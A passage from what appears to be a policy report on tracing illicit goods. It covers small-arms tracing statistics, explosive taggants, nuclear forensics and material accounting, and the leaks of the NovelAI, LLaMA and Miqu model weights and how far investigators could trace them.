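Governments also report on small arms every two years under the Programme of Action, but the tracing figure from these reports is more doubtful. According to the text of the 2025 report, authorities collected 860,598 weapons in 2022 and 2023 and traced 41 percent of them, compared with 9 percent in the previous two years. According to its chart, however, authorities had issued trace requests for 41.7 percent of the weapons and established the illicit origin of only 5.7 percent. If the chart is right, the 41 percent in the text refers to trace requests and overstates successful traces about sevenfold. The two periods also covered different numbers of countries, 29 in the earlier one and 67 in the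 later one.

A newer global figure may not be published soon. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), from the UN Statistics Division, lists the indicator but gives no figures or commentary for it. A draft of the Secretary-General's annual review, *SG Progress Report 2026* (2026), has no entry for target 16.4. UNODC has revised its questionnaire for the 2026–2027 cycle, and answers are due by 31 July 2026. UNODC's *From 3D printing to drones* says the new version is simpler and has better ways to record seizures, traces and the circumstances in which authorities recovered a weapon. The answers will contribute to a global study of firearms trafficking in 2027.

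Some national statistical offices publish no data for the indicator. Statistics Korea's *Proportion of seized, found or surrendered arms* lists the data as unavailable, a category for indicators with no national, international or substitute statistic. The American page, *Indicator 16.4.2*, run by the General Services Administration (GSA), has blank data fields. It also places the indicator in the UN's Tier 3, although Giezendanner and colleagues classify it as Tier 2, which is for indicators with a clear method but too little data. This suggests that nobody has updated the page for some time.

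These pages do not explain the gaps. One likely cause is that the data usually belong to police, customs or the armed forces. Vázquez del Mercado and colleagues note that few countries publish tracing data, which governments usually treat as restricted. A country may also trace guns without recording the results in the UN's categories. ATF's published totals, for example, do not show how many points of diversion it found.

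The measure counts a trace that is still under way as a failure, so a country that submits its figures promptly may look worse than one that waits. UNODC asks countries to correct the previous year's figures and publishes a two-year moving average, but UNODC and UNODA accept that some bias may remain.

### What a rising share would mean

The target is to reduce illicit arms flows, but the indicator does not measure them. Giezendanner and colleagues point out that a change in the figure could reflect a change in trafficking, better enforcement, better reporting or a combination of these. A rise in the figure therefore does not show whether trafficking has increased or decreased.

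Suppose trafficking doubles in the country from the earlier example. Police now seize 2,000 guns, of which 1,200 have readable marks. In the same year the government opens an electronic register, and police trace 780 of the marked guns. The indicator rises from 50 to 65 percent even though trafficking has doubled. Suppose instead that criminals start printing guns at home. Police seize the same 600 marked guns and trace the same 300, but they also seize 1,000 unmarked ones. The indicator stays at 50 percent, even though police now know the origin of only 19 percent of the guns they seized, down from 30 percent.

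The second case may become more common. In its summary of the Secretary-General's 2026 report on small arms, SEESAC, a UN centre for arms control in south-eastern Europe, says that 3D printing is making marking, tracing and record-keeping more complex.

Vázquez del Mercado and colleagues add that seizures often reflect the presence and capacity of the police. A force with more money, or with orders to look for guns, will seize more even if trafficking hasn't changed. They also note that countries with high tracing rates reported few seizures, and that some countries with many seizures traced few of the guns. A country could therefore rank well because its police seize few enough guns to trace them all.

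UNODC and UNODA concede much of this. They say that illicit flows are extremely difficult to measure directly because trafficking is underground, and that the indicator instead measures how efficiently the international community combats it. Past attempts at direct measurement support their caution. At the turn of the century, estimates of the illicit trade in small arms ranged from 10 to 50 percent of the value of the whole trade, and even the value of the legal trade is unknown.

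Even "efficiently" is too strong, because a country can trace guns well and still fail to stop traffickers. But the indicator is a reasonable measure of tracing, which has practical uses. If 200 pistols lead back to one police armoury, the government knows which armoury to investigate. Vázquez del Mercado and colleagues report that about 30,000 police guns were lost or stolen in South Africa between 2003 and 2023, so this kind of source can matter a great deal.

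The number of weapons in each group behind the indicator is also informative. Many in group F would suggest that police rarely ask for traces, whereas many in group D would suggest that marks or records are poor. These problems need different remedies, but the headline percentage doesn't show which one a country has.

It therefore makes sense to keep the indicator but stop treating it as evidence of whether the target is being met. Governments could publish it beside the total number of guns seized, the number seized without marks, and the number that civilians and state armouries report missing. Vázquez del Mercado and colleagues recommend similar additions. None of these figures would measure the flow of arms directly, but together they would make it harder to mistake better police work for less trafficking.

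### Tracing in war zones

In a war, there may be no police force able to seize a weapon and request a trace, so outside investigators do some of this work. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation based in Britain, sends staff to document weapons in conflict areas and then asks manufacturers and exporting governments about them. The UN Security Council also appoints panels of experts to monitor its arms embargoes. Panels working on Libya, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gathered photographs while interviewing officials and parties to the conflicts.

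Suppose investigators photograph a rifle in a militia's weapons store. Its marks identify the manufacturer, whose records show the rifle belonged to a batch for a foreign defence ministry. The exporting government confirms it licensed the sale and names the army meant to receive the rifles. If that army's records show that a particular barracks lost the rifle in 2016, the investigators have found the point of diversion. If the army does not reply, they know who was supposed to have the rifle but not how the militia got it.

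War often destroys the later records. After state authority in Libya collapsed in 2011, weapons spread to armed groups abroad and contributed to violence in Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso. An exporter might still be able to show that it sold a rifle to Libya, but nobody might be left who could say which depot had held it or who took it. Governments at war may also hand out weapons faster than they can record them properly. In the first two days of Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine gave civilians more than 25,000 automatic rifles and asked only for an identity card.

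Giezendanner and colleagues report that UN panels have nevertheless traced the origins of illicit arms transfers to groups in Yemen and Somalia. The panels' reports from 2024 and 2025 described increasingly sophisticated shipments that included parts and larger weapon systems as well as rifles. Some parts fall outside both national laws and international agreements, and buyers can use them to make weapons illegally.

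Such findings can expose a supplier or a smuggling route, but they do not show what share of weapons was traced across the whole war. Investigators can document only the weapons they can reach, and may choose unusual ones because those are more likely to reveal a new supplier. They also have limited staff. Of the 11 UN sanctions regimes with a body to monitor an arms embargo, only seven have a dedicated arms expert.

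## Explosives and nuclear material

A serial number works for a gun because the gun stays in one piece, but explosives and nuclear material can be divided, mixed and repacked. A number on the container becomes useless when a quarry worker throws away the dynamite box or a smuggler pours uranium powder into another jar. A lasting identifier has to be part of the substance. Manufacturers can add one to explosives, and nuclear material often has one already because its composition depends on how it was made.

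### Markers for finding explosives before they go off

The Montreal Convention of 1991, a treaty on plastic explosives, requires an additive that helps people find a bomb but does not help them trace it. Governments negotiated the treaty after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. Plastic explosives give off very little vapour, so manufacturers must mix in a chemical that evaporates more readily and that airport equipment can detect.

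National laws put the treaty into effect. Switzerland's explosives ordinance (Schweizerischer Bundesrat, *SprstV*, 2000) requires manufacturers to spread the marker evenly through the explosive, in at least the concentration the treaty sets. Germany's rule (gesetze.legal, *§ 6a 1. SprengV*) also covers military and police stocks. It bans making, storing, importing or exporting unmarked explosives, except in small amounts for purposes such as research.

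Every manufacturer can use the same detection marker, so finding it does not reveal who made the explosive. The marker can also raise false alarms. The US National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998) reports that when the Swiss tried detection markers in another type of explosive, they detected explosives workers and people taking heart medicine, but no criminals.

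### Taggants for tracing a bomb after the blast

An *identification taggant* is a coded additive meant to survive an explosion. *Taggants in Explosives* (1980), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explained that investigators who recovered the code from the debris could use it to list the last legal purchasers of that batch of explosives.

The best-tested taggant is a plastic chip that the American company 3M developed. It looks like a flake of paint, and the order of its coloured layers is the code. One layer responds to a magnet and another glows under ultraviolet light. Switzerland has required identification taggants since 1980. In the 1990s, its manufacturers used this chip and two Swiss products, all about a millimetre across.

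The National Research Council sent a delegation to the Swiss forensic laboratory in 1997. After a large bombing, the laboratory's staff vacuum the centre of the crater and sieve the debris. They pull out the magnetic particles and put them in a salt solution, in which the taggants float. They then read the taggants' colour code under a microscope, check it against their records and samples, and ask the manufacturer who bought explosives with that code.

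Tracing an explosive by its code usually produces a long list of possible sources. Each Swiss manufacturer used one code for all its products and changed it every six months, or sooner if it made a set tonnage. The government originally wanted a separate code for each product and batch, but manufacturers often ended up with two codes in one product, and the government dropped the requirement after two years. Shops did not record which production code they sold to which customer, and had to keep sales records for only five years. The laboratory kept its samples for 15 years, so it could identify a batch long after the sales records were gone.

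American investigators could sometimes do better without taggants. US law required production codes on the packaging and records of each sale, and ATF used these for 240 traces in 1995. But this method works only if investigators find the packaging, which the bomber may have thrown away or the explosion may have destroyed.

### What the Swiss results show

Swiss forensic scientists found taggants in about a quarter of the bomb attacks they recorded between 1984 and 1994, a count that includes criminals blowing open safes.

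| Attacks, 1984–1994 | Cases | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taggants found | 63 | 28 | 44.4% |
| No taggants found | 191 | 31 | 16.2% |

The National Research Council gives the total number of solved cases as 54, but the two rows add up to 59. If the total is right and only one row is wrong, the shares of cases solved are either 37 and 16 percent or 44 and 14 percent. Either way, the share is much higher for cases with taggants.

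That does not prove that police solved them because of the taggants. The other cases included fireworks, home-made mixtures and gunpowder for sport shooting, which anyone could buy without showing identification. Taggants appear only in commercial explosives, which a bomber had to buy with a licence or steal from a licence holder. A theft from a quarry gives police a place to start even if nobody recovers a taggant. Professional safe-breakers also strike repeatedly, so one arrest may clear several cases. Taggants can help by linking the attacks, and the Swiss police valued them for this.

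The possible benefit was also fairly small compared with the whole problem. If police had solved the cases with taggants at the same rate as the others, they would have solved about 10 instead of 28. Even if taggants caused the whole difference, they helped solve 18 more cases out of 254, or 7 percent.

The Swiss figures also cannot show how often investigators miss the particles. If the laboratory found fewer than ten, it concluded that the explosive was untagged, so it would have counted a tagged bomb as untagged if nobody recovered its particles. From 1989 to 1994, a decade after the requirement began, the Swiss recorded 21 uses of untagged dynamite and 10 of tagged dynamite. Old stock and foreign dynamite may explain much of the untagged use, but missed particles could explain some of it too. The laboratory thought that manufacturers were adding barely enough taggant for reliable recovery.

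High-profile bombings stopped after Switzerland introduced the rules. But the same law required buyers to pass an examination and lock up their explosives, and it cut the number of shops from at least 200 to fewer than 50. Political violence was also declining in that part of Europe. These other changes make it impossible to isolate the effect of the taggants.

Switzerland still requires identification taggants, which are substances added to explosives. Under the ordinance, they must reveal the explosive's origin and production period even after an explosion. The Swiss federal police (fedpol) list of explosives, *Sprengmittelliste Teil 1* (2026), exempts several products that workers mix at the blasting site.

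### Why the United States did not follow

The US government tested taggants in the late 1970s. The National Academies' *History of Taggant Research and Use* describes a trial in which four companies added 3M's taggant particles to 6.4 million pounds of packaged explosives, which miners and blasters then used in their ordinary work. Investigators recovered taggants in the case of a bomber named McFillen, who was convicted, but people still disagreed in 1998 about how much that evidence had mattered.

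The Office of Technology Assessment gave taggants qualified support in 1980. It found that the particles survived typical bombings and that investigators could usually recover them. It concluded that taggants could be very useful against some bombers, but that their value was questionable against the most sophisticated terrorists and professional criminals. It also warned that a programme that didn't tag gunpowder would be of limited use, because many bombers used gunpowder in pipe bombs. Congress chose not to require taggants and stopped paying for ATF's research. A 1995 report in The Spokesman-Review attributed the proposal's failure to opposition from the National Rifle Association and explosives manufacturers.

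The National Research Council returned to the question of adding taggants to explosives after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, in which the bomber used ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. Its main objection was cost, because most explosives in the United States were cheap mixtures based on ammonium nitrate, and taggants could have doubled their price.

| Explosive | Price per pound | Increase with larger particles | Increase with smaller particles |
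|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate and fuel oil | $0.15 | 60% | 109% |
| Premium dynamite | $1.50 | 6% | 11% |

Switzerland reported an increase of only about 13 percent for the ammonium nitrate mixture, because it used half as much taggant and its explosives already cost more. At the list prices in the American study, taggant for all 5 billion pounds of explosives that the United States produced in a year would have cost between $450 million and $815 million. A bulk discount might have reduced that cost, but manufacturers would also have had to pay for mixing and record-keeping.

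The safety of taggants was harder to establish. The 3M particles caused no known accidents in Switzerland, but tests found they could react with one smokeless powder and with explosives containing TNT. Critics said the tests used far more taggant than any manufacturer would, but the testers had done this on purpose, to allow for mixing errors and to speed up reactions that might otherwise take years to appear. An explosion at an Arkansas factory in 1979 led to a lawsuit that was settled out of court. The plaintiffs blamed taggants, but the National Research Council could not determine whether any were present in the explosion.

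Contamination was a problem for both industry and investigators. The plastic particles might last indefinitely in the environment. If a quarry blasted gypsum with tagged explosives, some of the particles could end up in wallboard. If a bomb later destroyed a building made with that wallboard, the rubble would contain two sets of taggants, and one would lead investigators to the quarry. Makers of glass, ceramics and computer chips worried that even tiny amounts could spoil their products.

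The Council recommended against requiring taggants at the current level of threat, but called for research so that a tested system would be ready if bombings increased. It also suggested a cheaper approach, which was to tag only the explosives sensitive enough for a detonator to set off directly. These made up less than 5 percent of US production, and a large ammonium nitrate bomb needs a more sensitive explosive as well as a detonator to set it off, so tagging them might help to trace the larger bombs. Nobody had yet tested whether enough taggant particles would survive the explosion of a bomb whose main charge was untagged.

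These objections seem strong for cheap bulk explosives and weaker for packaged ones. The Swiss programme shows that a small industry could use taggants for years at modest cost, but it doesn't show that a programme would repay its cost in a country with large mines and many more products.

Investigators could also learn something about the origin of untagged explosives. Each manufacturer knew the composition of its own ammonium nitrate pellets, so it could analyse pellets to determine whether they had come from its plant. Scientists use the same method on nuclear material.

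### Identifying nuclear material by its composition

Uranium and plutonium come in several *isotopes*, versions of the same element whose atoms differ in mass. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that percentage, so investigators can use it to tell how far a sample has been enriched. Uranium-236 is almost absent from nature but forms inside reactors, so a seized sample with much of it must contain uranium that has been through a reactor. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on the type of reactor and how long the fuel stayed in it.

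Impurities provide further clues. The trace elements in ore vary between deposits, and some survive processing. The chemicals and equipment used in a plant also leave traces.

Scientists can also estimate when somebody last purified the material. Uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230. Purification removes the thorium, which then builds up again at a known rate. For samples no more than a few decades old,

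age in years ≈ (thorium-230 atoms ÷ uranium-234 atoms) ÷ 0.0000028

If a laboratory finds 28 thorium-230 atoms for every million uranium-234 atoms, the material is about ten years old. This assumes that the last purification removed all the thorium. Any left behind makes the sample look older than it is.

To find out where a sample came from, investigators have to compare these measurements with a *reference library*, a collection of samples or data from known mines, factories and reactors. Suppose a sample has an enrichment level that six plants have produced. Two closed before the sample's last purification, and three used a process that leaves a different set of impurities. The sixth is then the best candidate, but if the library omits a seventh plant that could have made the material, investigators may confidently name the wrong one. Blending also makes identification harder, because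 a mixture of two batches may match neither.

No complete international library of nuclear material data exists. Governments keep much of the data secret because the composition of their material can reveal how they make fuel or weapons. A country can instead keep its own library and tell another government whether a sample matches, without handing over the data. This method depends on that country's honesty and the quality of its records.

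A seizure in Bulgaria shows how much laboratory analysis can reveal about the origin of nuclear material. In May 1999, customs officers at Ruse, on the border with Romania, searched a man's car and found a lead container holding a glass ampoule with a few grams of dark powder inside. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California later found that the powder was uranium oxide, enriched to about 73 percent uranium-235, with a large amount of uranium-236. They concluded that it came from spent reactor fuel that had originally been about 90 percent enriched, and that it had last been purified in 1993. The lead, wax and paper in the packaging pointed towards eastern Europe.

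The analysis established what the material was, what had happened to it and roughly when. Investigators have not publicly named the plant that lost it or the person who took it. As with guns, finding the person who had the material did not reveal how it had left lawful possession.

### What states report to the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear activity, keeps an Incident and Trafficking Database. States voluntarily report cases of nuclear and other radioactive material outside official control. The reports cover smuggling and attempted sales, but also lost equipment and improperly discarded medical or industrial sources, so the total is a poor measure of the theft of material for bombs.

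States reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The agency divides them by intent:

| Group | Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Share, 1993–2025 | Incidents in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Confirmed or likely | 8% (359 incidents) | 3 |
| II | Not enough information to decide | 24% | 21 |
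| III | Absent or unlikely | 68% | 123 |

In 2024, between 8 and 32 percent of all reported incidents involved trafficking or malicious use, depending on how many of the undetermined cases (Group II) did (IAEA, 2025). The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* explains that the agency classifies each incident by the information in the state's own report. A government that sends few details can therefore increase the number of undetermined cases even if its police know more.

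The total includes 730 thefts or attempted thefts. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) puts the share that occurred during authorised transport at nearly 70 percent for the past decade. Group I has only 359 incidents of every kind, so at least 371 of the 730 must fall outside it. For example, a thief who takes a van may not know that it contains a radioactive instrument. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026) reports that owners usually do not get stolen radioactive material back. Without recovered material, laboratories have no sample to examine, so even perfect analysis could not trace most thefts.

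A theft rate cannot be calculated from these reports. UN News' *Alarming trends in nuclear material trafficking highlight urgent security gaps* (2025) reported that only 32 of the 145 participating states submitted any in 2024. The other 113 may have had no incidents, missed them or chosen not to report them. As with gun seizures, the count also depends on how hard each country looks.

The database also has no denominator, such as the number of radioactive sources in use or the number of shipments. It can show that many reported thefts happened during transport, but not the chance that a given shipment will be stolen. Thefts in transport may also be easier to detect, because people notice a missing vehicle sooner than a missing instrument in a storeroom.

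### Checking the stock

Nuclear plants do not have to wait for somebody to find stolen material. They measure what they hold and compare it with their records, a practice called *material accounting*. Over a given period,

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. Ignoring measured waste and radioactive decay, which plants also subtract, it should have 600 kilograms left. If it measures only 560, 40 kilograms are unaccounted for.

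The gap may be a theft, but it may also be plutonium stuck in pipes or a measurement error. If the plant can measure its yearly flow only to within 1 percent, the error could be 80 kilograms, and a gap of 40 kilograms would not be surprising. Yet the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a first nuclear bomb. An insider might therefore remove a dangerous quantity over time without creating a noticeable gap, so plants and inspectors also use seals, cameras and frequent checks. Accounting is much more reliable for whole fuel assemblies, which staff can count by serial number, than for powders and liquids.

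An owner who keeps an inventory, even an uncertain one, can detect a theft before anyone sees the stolen goods, without relying on a smuggler's mistake at a border or another government's report of what its police found. A discrepancy in the inventory doesn't identify the thief, but it gives the owner a reason to investigate.

### What carries over to model weights

The nuclear case suggests that investigators could recognise a stolen model by its internal patterns even if the developer had not marked it, provided they had something to compare it with. A developer can check a suspect file against its own weights, but police with an unknown file would need access to the weights of many closed models, or help from the companies that hold them. Those companies have good reasons not to put their most valuable files in a shared library. It may suit them better to keep their own reference data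 and answer questions about possible matches, as some governments do with nuclear material.

Material accounting cannot detect the copying of model weights, because it relies on theft reducing the owner's stock, and copying a file leaves the original in place. A developer could count every copy on its servers and check every number in each one without finding any change after a theft. To detect the copying, the developer would need records of who read the file and where the data went.

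## Three leaked models, NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

Between October 2022 and January 2024, three AI developers found their model weights circulating on the internet without their consent. Each could recognise its own model, but it was harder to establish who had leaked the weights, and the companies named nobody in their public statements. They also didn't say how many copies were circulating or how many crimes, if any, people had committed with them.

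### NovelAI

NovelAI, run by the company Anlatan, is a subscription service that generates stories and pictures. In October 2022 an intruder got into the company's private files, and the weights of its image model spread by torrent. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so no single website can delete it. The intruder had no right to the weights, which makes this a theft, although most people call it a leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed thefts. It may have considered only leading models or judged the public evidence too weak.

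Anlatan's takedown notices, or requests to remove material on copyright grounds, provide some of that evidence. A Hugging Face discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA*, reproduces two notices that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November 2022. Anlatan complained that people were distributing NovelAI's leaked checkpoints (saved files of weights) through Colab notebooks, web pages that run code on Google's computers. On 30 November, Anlatan (2022) sent GitHub, a code-sharing site, a notice listing one repository (a project folder) and 23 copies that other users had made of it.

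The main repository linked to the leaked files and contained part of NovelAI's server software. Anlatan said it had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before. It gave no contact details for the user and did not claim that the user was the intruder. GitHub published the notice without recording what happened to each of the 24 repositories.

Altered versions are harder to find. NovelAI had built its image model by retraining Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, and hobbyists often blend two descendants of Stable Diffusion by averaging their numbers:

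merged weight = (1 − a) × weight in model A + a × weight in model B

If *a* is 0.3, a weight that is 0.50 in model A and 0.10 in model B becomes 0.38 in the merged model. After a merge and some retraining, the new file may have almost no weights equal to the corresponding weights in the stolen one. A general resemblance doesn't prove much either, because descendants of Stable Diffusion tend to resemble one another.

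In the Hugging Face discussion, one user claimed that the publisher of an image model called Anything v3 had confessed to copyright infringement, but others dismissed the posts as spam. Blends containing the stolen weights very probably exist, since the files were free and merging is easy. However, this exchange is poor evidence that Anything v3 is one of them, and it doesn't help estimate how many there are.

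### LLaMA and the leaker's download link

Meta (2023) announced the language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Academics, industry laboratories and people affiliated with government or civil society organisations could apply for the weights, and Meta decided on each application case by case. On 2 or 3 March (reports differ), somebody posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak and said some people had tried to circumvent its approval process.

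Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, grew impatient with the slow torrent and looked through the files that had already arrived. The leaker had mistakenly left their private download link from Meta in one of them, and the link still worked. Presser published it. Meta shut it off about two hours later, but Presser then copied all 235 gigabytes to a hosting service that doesn't charge for downloads. He assumed that thousands of people downloaded the model as a result.

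Presser told a reporter that he thought Meta could trace the leaker. Meta had probably generated a separate link for each approved applicant, so it could search its list for the one in the torrent. Meta also cancelled that link, so unless it cancelled every link at once, it presumably found this one in its records and could see who had received it.

But the recipient of the link was not necessarily the leaker. A researcher might have forwarded it to a colleague, or somebody might have applied under a false name. Once Presser had published the link, Meta's download logs would also have included many downloads by strangers, so only those from before the torrent appeared would have been much use in tracing the leaker.

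Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* described the clue as an identifier code that Meta had put in the model to catch leakers. Presser's account is more reliable on this point because he used the link himself. The difference matters for tracing because anyone can delete a link before passing on the weights, while a mark within the weights stays in every exact copy.

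Meta probably didn't mark each recipient's copy of LLaMA individually. The engineer Matthew Di Ferrante told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with the official one and that they matched (*Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*). If they matched in every number, the weights could not show which recipient's copy had leaked, but the article doesn't say how thoroughly he compared them. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak had come from, so outsiders don't know whether the company privately identified the recipient whose copy leaked.

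### What the takedown notices achieved

Meta first asked Hugging Face to take down a page offering LLaMA. A Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, announced the request in *Legal issue(s)* and invited both sides to comment in public.

On 20 March, more than two weeks after the torrent appeared, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about Presser's repository. Meta's agent had looked at a sample of the copies other users made and believed that all or most of them also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

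The figure of 403 does not count copies of LLaMA, because Presser's repository held a short script that fetched the weights from somewhere else. The torrent continued to work without the repository. Some people may have copied the script without downloading the model, and others could have downloaded the model without visiting GitHub.

GitHub later restored at least Presser's repository. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarised a Business Insider report from early 2024, GitHub did so after the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. Meta did not appear to have taken further legal action.

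A developer that wanted to measure the success of its takedowns would need this fraction:

share of copies removed = copies removed ÷ copies in circulation

Both numbers are unknown for LLaMA, but the notice shows that GitHub can disable hundreds of pages in response to a single complaint. Disabling them may have slowed the spread among people who relied on a convenient script, but those people had already had more than two weeks to use it.

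### What senators asked Meta

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of a Senate subcommittee on technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023 and requested answers by 15 June. In their U.S. Senate letter (2023), they asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what safeguards it had used to stop them from publishing the weights. They also asked what Meta had done to track how LLaMA was distributed, altered and eventually used, including in fraud and spam on Meta's own platforms.

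The number of approved researchers would have shown how many people could have leaked the model. Records of its later use, if Meta had any, would have helped to begin counting misuse. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment to the press while reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science.

The senators put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. Their argument was reasonable, because Meta sent complete files to outsiders and relied on a licence to stop them from sharing. If each copy had been identifiable, Meta might have deterred more people by telling recipients so. The senators suggested the stronger precaution of letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers.

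### Miqu and the unnamed employee

In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and a post on 4chan drew attention to it. Users suspected that it came from the French company Mistral, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed it. VentureBeat quoted him as blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The Decoder reported that Miqu was an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

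Mensch said that the leaked copy was quantised (its numbers were stored with less precision to make the file smaller) and watermarked (it contained a planted mark). A different watermark for each customer could have identified the source of the leak, whereas a shared one would have proved only that the model was Mistral's.

Mensch did not say which method Mistral had used, or whether the watermark had helped. He said Mistral had supplied the old model to "a few selected customers", so the company might have found the source by asking them. The employee might also have confessed. Miqu is therefore not proof that watermarks can trace a leak.

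Mistral seems to have made no serious attempt to remove the model. On the model's Hugging Face page, someone proposed an edit titled *Might consider attribution*, which commenters treated as a good-humoured response from Mensch. One wrote that Mistral had let the model stay. Others asked Mistral to publish the full-precision version, and one said that people had already converted the leaked copy back to a higher-precision format several times. Conversion can't restore the lost detail, but it makes the model easier to retrain. It also changes how the file stores its numbers, so a search for exact copies of the original file would miss the converted ones.

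### How far each investigation got

The public evidence on the three cases is uneven:

| | NovelAI | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the weights | An intruder | Probably an approved recipient | A customer's employee, according to Mistral |
| Time to discovery | Not given in Anlatan's notices | Meta cancelled the leaker's link within days of the torrent | Mistral confirmed the leak in the month of the upload |
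| Which model? | Identified | Identified | Identified |
| Which copy? | Not stated | Meta may know from the link | Mistral says it knows the customer |
| Who let it out? | Nobody named | Nobody named | Described but not named |
| Removal | Anlatan reported 24 GitHub repositories; outcome unknown | GitHub disabled 403 repositories and restored at least one | Mistral apparently let the model stay |
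| Copies in circulation | No count | No count | No count |
| Misuse documented | Unauthorised distribution | A few early uses, but no count of crimes | None in Mensch's statement |

All three companies could identify which model had leaked. Only Mistral claimed publicly to know who was responsible, and it gave no evidence. The share of leaks traced to whoever was responsible is therefore one in three if Mistral's claim counts, and zero if tracing requires a name or evidence that outsiders can check. Three cases are too few to estimate reliably how often investigators succeed.

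The times to discovery also make the developers look better at detecting theft than they were. In each case somebody published the weights, so the companies did not have to detect the copying. The leaker or intruder may have held the file for days or months before it was published.

### Predictions of mass misuse

After the LLaMA leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect a lot of personalised spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or sending money). The Verge contrasted this with a blog post by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who said people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models but there seemed to be no documented cases. They excluded student cheating and error-filled AI journalism because the people responsible did not intend harm.

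LLaMA was hard to use at first. It was not a finished chatbot, and Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI expected the need for powerful hardware to be the main constraint. Within days, however, a user reported running the largest version on a single rented processor for $1.50 an hour, and others ran smaller versions on ordinary computers.

Three months after the leak, Blumenthal and Hawley could cite only modest examples of its use. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford researchers had built a chatbot called Alpaca from it, then withdrew Alpaca because of its false answers and rising costs. The senators also showed that LLaMA would write a message in which the sender pretended to be someone's son and asked for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. This proved that LLaMA could help with fraud, but it was not evidence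 that anyone had used it that way.

These examples do not show a wave of fraud, but that is only weak evidence that none occurred, because fraud is so hard to link to a particular model. Nobody had a baseline for personalised fraud either. To test Ladish's prediction, researchers would have needed to know how much there was before March 2023, how much there was afterwards, and how much of the change involved LLaMA.

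The question became harder to answer on 18 July 2023, when Meta released a newer model, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Fortune (2023) reported that only companies with at least 700 million monthly users needed special permission, so the restriction did not affect small criminal groups. For about four and a half months before the release, people whom Meta had not approved could get LLaMA's weights only through the leak or from someone willing to break the licence.

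Suppose that in the following year police identify the model used in 100 frauds, and find that 90 involved Llama 2 and 10 involved the original LLaMA. Without the leak, some or all of those 10 fraudsters might have used Llama 2 or another free model instead. The leak could therefore account for anywhere from none to 10 of the frauds, and identifying the models would not show how many. If the leak also made Meta more willing to publish Llama 2, it contributed to some of the other 90, but that would be even harder to establish.

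People could easily blame the LLaMA leak for a later military use that may not have depended on it. GZERO Media reported that Chinese university researchers, some with ties to the army, had used Llama 2 to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for intelligence analysis and other military work. The article dates Llama 2 to February 2023, when Meta announced the original LLaMA. If the researchers did use Llama 2, they could have downloaded it lawfully, so ChatBIT does not belong in a count of harm from the leak.

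### Reported leaks at Anthropic in 2026

A count of leaked weights should also exclude two events at Anthropic in 2026 that news reports called leaks. In April, Fortune (2026) covered claims that an unauthorised group had been using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model continuously since its release. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. Such access would let the group use the model without having a copy of its weights.

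The other was an accidental leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The code controls how the tool directs a model and does not contain the model's weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that Anthropic used a copyright request to have more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub. One programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and that version remained available. Anthropic had far more copies removed than Meta did, but the figure still doesn't show what share of the copies disappeared.

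The Mythos report is still relevant to tracing leaked weights. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but the security executive David Lindner told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. If a developer gave weights to that many companies and marked each company's copy differently, investigators could trace a leak to one company and still have hundreds of possible leakers.

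## Marks and fingerprints in model weights

A mark inside the copy itself is harder to remove than the download link in the LLaMA torrent. Film studios used such marks long before AI developers had weights to protect. Each winter, studios send advance copies of films, called *screeners*, to members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, who vote on the Oscars. For the 2004 awards, the studios hid a different mark in each member's copy. The Academy also made members promise in writing not to share their screeners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suspected Movie Pirate Arrested*.

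In January 2004, Warner Bros. told the FBI that people could download *The Last Samurai* and *Mystic River* from the internet. Investigators checked the downloads for hidden marks, and the marks in seven films led to one Academy member, the actor Carmine Caridi, the U.S. Department of Justice (2004) reported. He admitted sending his screeners to a friend in Illinois, Russell Sprague, and said he had thought Sprague simply loved films.

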